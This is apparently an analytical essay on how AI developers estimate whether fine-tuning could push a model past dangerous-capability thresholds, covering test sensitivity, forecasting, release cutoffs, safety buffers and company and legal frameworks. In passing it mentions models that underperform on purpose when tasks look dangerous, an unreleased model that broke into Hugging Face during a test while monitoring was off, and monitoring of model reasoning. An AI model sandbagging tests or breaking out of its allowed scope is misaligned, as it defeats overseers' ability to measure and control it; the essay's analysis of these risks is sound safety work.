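Developers usually test for a danger in several ways, but several reassuring results are much stronger evidence than one only if the tests are unlikely to fail together. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold and each of three tests has a 20% chance of missing it. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all three miss is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But the tests may share a weakness, such as a bad scaffold or a model that underperforms whenever a task looks dangerous. If half of each test's 20% comes from a single failure that defeats all three tests, the chance that all three miss is just over 10%.

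The same problem affects estimates of the gain. If one team runs three fine-tuning experiments with the same data and training software, the results are not three independent estimates of what an attacker could do.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a formal model of how testing falls behind. It places danger on a single scale, *y*. A test sensitivity function, *r*(*y*), describes how well the tests detect each level of danger, and the developer's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If the model's true level is *y*ₜ, the probability that the estimate is no higher than *ŷ* is

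*F*(*ŷ*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), integrated from *ŷ* to *y*ₜ

The model leaves out false alarms, so the estimate can never be too high. It is too low on average, and with a constant sensitivity *k*, the average shortfall settles at 1/*k*.

Bova and colleagues measure danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. They compare a developer whose tests are sensitive with one whose tests are a quarter as sensitive. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. As the systems' danger rises from 5 to 10, the developer with the less sensitive tests has an 8% chance, exp(−0.5 × 5), of never noticing that they have passed the threshold. When it does notice, it is on average 1.5 units late, compared with 0.5 for the developer with the more sensitive tests.

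Now suppose neither developer has built good tests for anything above level 6, and sensitivity there drops to 0.1. The chance of missing the crossing altogether becomes

exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) ≈ 41%

for the developer with the weaker tests and about 9% for the other. If the threshold itself is in the poorly tested range, both developers miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. Fine-tuning could create this situation quickly. Tests that suit the released model may be too easy for a version that someone has trained much further.

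The numbers in these cases are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say accurate values would usually be hard to find. Their model also assumes that the results of new tests at a given level are independent of earlier results. If the new tests have the same errors as the old ones, the chance of missing a crossing is higher than the formula predicts.

A late warning does more harm the faster models improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for an evaluation every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* recounts that the company later lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. In Bova and colleagues' terms, it accepted a longer delay in return for more sensitive tests. Anthropic informally assumes that a year of gains from fine-tuning and better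 tools is equivalent to tripling a model's compute, which works out to a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six.

More frequent tests can't solve every problem of this kind. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a strategy in which testers watch for a precursor, a lesser ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor so soon that it arrives between two rounds of tests, and testing more often would help with that. But if it appears without the precursor, testers get no warning however often they test. *Declare and Justify* (2024) adds that there are no good methods for establishing which abilities will come first. Targeted fine-tuning makes the problem worse, because an attacker can train one skill without the others that normally develop alongside it.

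### Scoring the forecasts

A numerical forecast can be scored against what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If the event happened, a forecast of 80% would score 0.04 and a forecast of 30% would score 0.49. Anthropic's "substantial probability" could mean either, so it can't be scored. It is also debatable whether the event happened, since the company applied the ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them.

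One good score proves little, because a forecaster who says 80% should be wrong a fifth of the time. Many forecasts together can be checked for calibration, which means that events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. Checking this takes a lot of data, since a conventional statistical test would need around 200 independent cases to reliably distinguish a true rate of 26% from one of 35%. *Declare and Justify* points out that there may be few generations of AI models before they become dangerous, which makes it hard to build a track record.

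The team could check its forecasts much sooner by predicting scores than by waiting for models to cross thresholds. Before each fine-tuning experiment, it could write down the score it expects, along with 10th and 90th percentiles. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about one result in ten should be above the 90th percentile. Every experiment then tests the upper tail of the distribution, which matters most for distant thresholds, even if no model comes near one. The team could practise on harmless skills, where experiments are cheaper and it can publish the results. Results from tests of the same model are not independent, so twenty tests of one model provide much less evidence than one test each of twenty models.

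Open-weight models offer another source of outcomes for checking forecasts. For example, anyone who forecast in June how far further training could raise GLM-5.2's hacking scores could check that forecast about two months later, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Public results show only what people chose to attempt and publish, so they set a lower bound on what was possible. For a closed model, the developer has to pay a team to do the training. Otherwise, a forecast that nobody could take the model past the threshold may look correct only because nobody tried.

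### Numbers or words

Putting a number on each step makes people say what they believe and shows where they disagree. *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* reports that trying to quantify its threat models helped the company decide which capabilities and scenarios to prioritise. The lognormal calculation has a similar use, even though its inputs are invented. It shows that another experiment to refine the median gain would do little to settle a disagreement over a threshold 40 times away, while evidence on how often large gains occur could change the estimated probability severalfold.

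The objection is that a figure such as 2.7% looks like a measurement. Someone may copy it from an appendix into a summary without the actor, budget or period it assumes, and readers will reasonably assume that the second digit is justified. The figure is also easy to manipulate. A developer could get a result below 5% for the distant threshold by choosing any 90th percentile below about 25, and no existing data could show that the choice was wrong.

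Describing the probability in words avoids false precision, but a developer who calls a crossing "unlikely" has still made an assumption about large gains, and outsiders can't see what it was. It seems better to publish the number with its inputs, and to give a range where the inputs are guesses. In the illustrative case, the range would be 3% to 12% for a threshold 40 times away, depending on whether the 90th percentile of the gain is 20 or 50. Whether the developer can act on a range this wide depends on the cutoff it has chosen.

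## Making release decisions when the gain is uncertain

A developer has to release a model or hold it back even when the chance that fine-tuning will take it past a threshold could be anywhere from 3% to 12%. Either choice can turn out to be a mistake. Let *C* be the cost of a needless delay, in which the developer holds back a model that nobody would have taken past the threshold. Let *M* be the cost of a wrong release, in which somebody does take it past. If the probability of a crossing is *p*, releasing the model has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Holding back is the cheaper choice when

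*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

If *M* is 20 times *C*, the cutoff is 1/21, or about 5%. In the last section's example of a threshold 40 times away, one forecaster put the probability at 2.7% and another at 12%. A developer using this cutoff would release the model under the first forecast but not the second, although the measured score is the same.

The forecasters' disagreement affects the decision only when *M* is between about 7 and 36 times *C*. Below that range, release is justified under both forecasts, and above it, neither justifies release. Within the range, a developer that can't tell which forecaster is right can average the two probabilities, weighted by how much it trusts each. When *M* is 20 times *C*, for example, the developer should hold the model back if it gives the second forecaster more than a 22% chance of being right.

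### What the two costs include

*M* is the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that crossing the threshold leads to one. It is smaller than the full cost because a model can cross a threshold without anyone using it to cause a catastrophe. The cost and the chance are both hard to estimate, and a developer's definition of severe harm can determine the result.

OpenAI defines severe harm in two ways. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains its main rules on dangerous capabilities, sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Suppose a needless delay costs $100 million (*C*) and a crossing has a 1% chance of leading to harm. For harm of $200 billion, *M* is $2 billion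 and the cutoff is about 5%. For harm of $1 billion, *M* is $10 million and the cutoff is about 91%.

The developer bears much of *C* in lost sales, while other people bear most of *M*. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore set the cutoff too high. But delay can hurt other people too. When OpenAI announced that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it argued that such models should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the least careful companies set the pace, which could make the world less safe. Both arguments are reasons to estimate a higher *C*, and they come from companies that profit from releasing models.

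### Turning a cutoff into a buffer

Developers usually work with safety buffers instead of probabilities, but they can convert a probability cutoff into a buffer. A buffer is wide enough when a model just below the trigger has at most the cutoff probability of crossing the threshold. For a cutoff of 5%, the first forecaster's distribution requires a buffer of about 30 times the training compute, and the second's requires about 100 times.

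The table shows what this means for a test on which a score of 60 is dangerous and ten times more compute adds 8 points. It also includes a sixfold compute buffer, the size Anthropic chose in 2023. The last column assumes that the developer's new models improve by 8 points a year, the same gain as from ten times more compute.

| Buffer | Score that triggers action | Time from trigger to danger |
|---|---|---|
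| 6 times | 54 | 9 months |
| 30 times | 48 | 18 months |
| 100 times | 44 | 2 years |

A score of 50 passes under the narrowest buffer but triggers action under the other two. The narrowest buffer is 6 points wide, barely more than the 5-point standard error of a 100-task test. Even the first forecaster, who expects fewer large gains, gives a 43% chance that fine-tuning helps as much as using more than 6 times the compute, so a developer relying on this buffer would often add its safeguards too late.

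The widest buffer would require safeguards or a delay too early, two years before the developer's own new models became dangerous. Each false alarm also makes it easier for people inside the company to argue for a narrower buffer.

### How Anthropic's buffers changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained several numerical margins. In its tests of autonomous action, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. A model could therefore reach the threshold with an average success rate of 5%, by solving half of the tasks one time in ten and never solving the rest. A bar this low makes sense if further training can make rare successes common. In the first section's example of reinforcement learning, training multiplied the odds of a right answer by 148. The same increase in odds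 would raise a 10% success rate to 94%.

The policy also called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic had to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It informally estimated that three months of improvements in fine-tuning and tools were worth a factor of about 1.3. Multiplying that by the fourfold growth gives about 5.3, just within the buffer. After the company lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024, the same calculation gives 6.9, which exceeds the buffer.

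Anthropic removed the buffer in the same revision. In the policy's list of changes, it explains that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. Anthropic also dropped a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation, and instead required testers to match the efforts they expected from potential adversaries.

Anthropic had already had trouble applying the old rule. In its public record of policy updates, the company admits that the 2024 tests in one field were not designed to establish the 6-times buffer, so staff relied on observation and rough predictions (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need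 quantitative predictions later.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced much of this system. GovAI notes that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The policy still describes capability thresholds, but the full set of protections for each is now a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. Anthropic still promises that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors on a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

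Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, each report has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, state whether Anthropic thinks a model has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. The required contents don't include a numerical buffer or the informal forecasts of later gains that version 2 called for. The industry recommendations still address fine-tuning by outsiders, since those for the most advanced biological and chemical weapons cover attackers with stolen or modified weights.

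In a Risk Report, Anthropic can weigh a model's abilities together with its safeguards, which a buffer on test scores didn't allow. But under the first policy, an outsider could name a result that would oblige Anthropic to act, and doing so is much harder now. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

### Alert thresholds at Google and judgement at OpenAI

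Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still includes an explicit buffer by setting alert thresholds below its critical levels. An alert can combine test results with expert opinion instead of relying on a single score. After a round of post-training, Google checks whether the model has become materially more capable, using general benchmarks and sometimes shorter versions of its dangerous-capability tests. These checks should catch many gains from the company's own fine-tuning.

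When a model reaches the alert, Google examines it more closely and prepares a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may reset the alert instead, so reaching the alert commits Google to an investigation and a plan but not necessarily to stronger protection. Google can also adjust the alert or test more often when progress is fast. Some flexibility is necessary because models may gain the same number of points in six months one year and in six weeks the next.

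Google accepts that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers do, so it says it needs conservative tests. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect other groups to try much harder than Google to speed up that work. Google can therefore also judge a model's research ability by how much the model accelerates its own researchers, but it has no similar record for biological weapons.

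OpenAI relies most openly on judgement. It sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, and a score above an indicative threshold suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs all the evidence, including how trustworthy the tests are, and can ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies. If the automated scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude from those scores alone that the model is below the capability threshold. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

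OpenAI uses what it calls appropriate safety margins but does not give their size. For example, it says it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they were. In effect, the margin grows with the company's uncertainty. How much protection this gives depends on what OpenAI accepts as sufficient evidence that a model is below the threshold.

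The *Preparedness Framework* treats fine-tuning differently depending on who does it. OpenAI has to reconsider its earlier assessment if it starts offering fine-tuning for an existing model or publishes the weights, and its testers should fine-tune a model whose weights it plans to release. But when OpenAI itself fine-tunes a model that was below its High threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its abilities have increased significantly. That default is sensible for small adjustments but riskier for training aimed at one skill, because general tests can miss the gain. Cursor's training, for example, added 25 points on one programming test and less than one point on another.

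### What the EU and California require

Neither the EU nor California sets a numerical buffer. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation, match what people likely to misuse the model could realistically do, and guard against models that underperform on purpose. Their criteria for accepting a risk must include a safety margin, of a size they choose, that allows for under-elicitation, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that work less well than expected.

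California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the developer assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but the law doesn't specify a level of elicitation or a margin. The law applies to a model once its training has used more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

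These rules make it easier to check whether a company followed its own procedure than whether its margin was large enough. OpenAI could satisfy a rule requiring a margin with either a sixfold or a 100-fold margin, and the two would lead to opposite decisions about the model that scored 50.

### How much elicitation is enough

Testers can always try another prompt, a larger token budget or a longer training run, so they need a reason to stop. Anthropic's old 1% rule was easy to audit, but it set a larger amount for models that cost more to train, even though attackers' budgets don't grow with the developer's spending. The amount was $500,000 for a model that cost $50 million to train and $10 million for one that cost $1 billion. One percent also looks small beside current practice, since one estimate puts the reasoning stage of DeepSeek-R1 at about 20% of its initial training compute.

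A better principle is to match what an adversary could do. OpenAI tries to approximate the high end of what it expects attackers to achieve by testing a helpful-only version of the model with the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds. The developer still has to decide which actors to consider, and for an open-weight model there are very many.

A developer can also stop experimenting once no plausible result would change its decision. Suppose a developer gives the two forecasters equal weight. The average probability is about 7.4%, so the developer should hold the model back, at an expected cost of 0.93*C*. If an experiment could show which forecaster was right, the developer would release the model in one case, at an expected cost of 0.54*C*, and hold it back in the other, at 0.88*C*, for an average of 0.71*C*. The experiment is therefore worth up to about 0.22*C*, or $22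 million if a needless delay costs $100 million.

That is an upper limit, since no real experiment would settle the question completely. If *M* were 100 times *C*, the developer would hold the model back whichever forecaster was right, so the experiment would be worth nothing for this decision. Developers can therefore stop testing early when a model is far from the cutoff, and should reserve expensive tests for models near it.

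Critics say that companies do not test the most capable versions of their models. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, has given developers low marks on this point. The developers' documents support part of the criticism. Anthropic admitted to leaving out basic elicitation techniques in 2024. OpenAI's framework mentions fine-tuning for testing only for models whose weights the company will release, although a thief could also fine-tune stolen weights.

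Unreleased models can also be more capable than anything the public has. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on that model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

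Developers give several reasons for stopping short of maximum elicitation. One is the resources it requires. OpenAI now releases models more often, and it relies on automated tests for each release, with deeper studies from time to time to check them. Another is realism. A test that assumes an attacker has the model's weights would overstate the danger from a customer who can only send prompts to a hosted model. Both are fair reasons for leaving out some tests if the developer states which attackers its results cover and allows for the risk from others.

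A further reason is that a developer with strong safeguards may not need an exact score. If it protects a model as though it were past the threshold, it doesn't matter much whether the true score is 55 or 65. For a hosted model, this is the best of the three reasons, though the decision then depends on how strong the safeguards are, which is also uncertain.

### Adding safeguards instead of waiting

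The rule *C* / (*C* + *M*) offers only two choices, but a developer can often release a model with extra protection. Suppose safeguards cost a tenth as much as a needless delay and prevent 80% of the expected harm. With *M* at 20 times *C*, the expected costs, in units of *C*, are:

| Probability of a crossing | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
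| 12% | 2.40 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

Releasing with safeguards now has the lowest expected loss at both probabilities, so the forecasters no longer have to settle their disagreement. It is better than releasing without safeguards whenever the probability of a crossing is above 0.6%, and holding the model back is better only above 18%. The result depends on how well the safeguards work. At a 12% probability, they have to prevent about two thirds of the harm for release to be better than holding back.

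OpenAI's handling of Astra in 2026 roughly followed this pattern. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, its highest threshold. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of dangerous actions. It did all this before it had finished testing.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems, and the largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. OpenAI described the delays to its research as costly, so *C* was far from zero even for a precaution of a few weeks.

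By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to decide that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, on which GLM-5.3 had scored 54.4. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI worried that some of the test had been in the training data. So it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts run the model against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

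OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). It initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures help in judging whether the safeguards prevent enough harm, but attackers will keep looking for the 8.5% of requests that Astra doesn't refuse, and systems outside the model that block suspicious requests have to stop them.

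Treating a threshold as crossed when nobody can rule it out is a reasonable way to act on uncertain evidence, and it is becoming common. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic found a crossing increasingly hard to rule out with confidence, so it published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, which the policy would have required only after a crossing. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google, in its assessment of that model, could not rule out various thresholds either. This approach becomes insufficient as models approach the highest thresholds, because someone eventually has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough for the most dangerous ability the model might have.

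### Models that nobody can withdraw

The developer of a hosted model can retest it when a new fine-tuning method appears, and can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. This lowers *M*, because a mistake does harm only until the developer notices it. If the chance to correct a mistake cuts *M* from 20 times *C* to 5 times *C*, the cutoff rises from 5% to 17%, and a model with a 12% chance of crossing the threshold becomes acceptable. *M* falls only if the developer keeps testing, and the developer still can't undo harm already done or recover a stolen copy.

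None of this helps once the weights are public. The third column of the previous table then offers almost no useful options, so a developer considering an open-weight release has to choose between releasing the model and delaying it.

The period also has no end. Suppose new techniques triple what an attacker can get from fine-tuning each year, as in Anthropic's informal estimate for post-training enhancements. A threshold 40 times away on the day of release is then effectively 13 times away after one year and 4.4 times away after two. On the first forecaster's distribution, the probability of a crossing rises as follows:

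| Time since release | Effective distance to the threshold | Probability of a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 times | 2.7% |
| 1 year | 13 times | 18% |
| 2 years | 4.4 times | 54% |

It passes 5% after about three months, so a release that looks safe to the more optimistic forecaster is safe only for a short period. Assuming steady tripling is probably too pessimistic over several years, because gains on a fixed model must level off eventually. But a developer of open weights has to decide how many years of gains to count, and that choice can matter more than the forecasters' disagreement.

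Google's alert thresholds don't fit open releases well, since they cover only the time until the next assessment. The buffer would have to cover the whole period in which the model could still be useful to an attacker. That period ends when better models are freely available, which is why developers of open models so often compare themselves with their competitors.

### Comparing a model with what is already available

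Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what other models already make possible. Absolute risk is the total danger from using the model, regardless of what else is available. If a model is no more dangerous than one anyone can already download, holding it back prevents little harm and denies people its benefits. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both used such comparisons to support their open-weight releases.

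The argument can be sound for each release and still fail for a series of them, as OpenAI warned in its study of gpt-oss. Suppose developers accept any open model that scores no more than 2 points above the best one already available. Five releases could then take the best score from 50 to a dangerous 60 without any single decision looking important. A 100-task test would have trouble detecting each 2-point step, because the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 7 points.

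A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI defines its High threshold for biology by comparison with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's new model doesn't move it. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons similarly compares the model's help with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The companies use these baselines to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they can still take competitors into account when they decide what to do about it.

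The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other company's, which prevents a direct race to the bottom but still lets the least careful company determine how far OpenAI can lower them.

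Google may find a remaining risk acceptable partly because of the abilities and safeguards of other public models. It can also accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. Google's framework therefore doesn't automatically bar it from publishing the weights of a model that reaches a critical level.

Anthropic's current policy addresses the problem partly through disclosure. The company must acknowledge significant absolute risk in its Risk Reports, even when its own contribution is small. If that small contribution is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve the report. These rules make a gradual rise in risk easier to see, but they don't set a level at which the rise must stop, and no single company could enforce one.

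### Room to move the line

A developer that decides case by case can change its standard without anyone noticing. Outsiders can't use an unpublished standard, like the one METR complained about in its review of the gpt-oss tests, to tell whether a model passed because it was clearly below the threshold or because the company moved the threshold.

The *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical ability until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The April 2025 version doesn't describe those safeguards, though OpenAI had expected to update it before reaching that level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already suspected of having Critical ability, OpenAI said it would revise the framework. Two weeks later, it concluded that its safeguards were sufficient. They may well have been, but outsiders had no earlier standard to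 compare them with.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. It cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that the company held back when it needed more time to meet its standards.

A developer can also change a published threshold openly. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research, partly to specify that it would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace of progress constant. The list of changes includes this decision and the company's reasons, so people who disagree can see why it was made.

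Publishing every test would help attackers and let developers train models to pass, so some secrecy is justified. A developer could still write down its release rule before testing and give it to an outside reviewer, who could later check whether the company had followed it. The rule would name the actors, budget and period, the highest acceptable probability, and what the company would do if the estimate exceeded that limit. Anthropic already plans to show outside reviewers nearly unredacted Risk Reports in some cases. It asks for their comments within 30 days, but does not yet require those comments before its board has considered the report.
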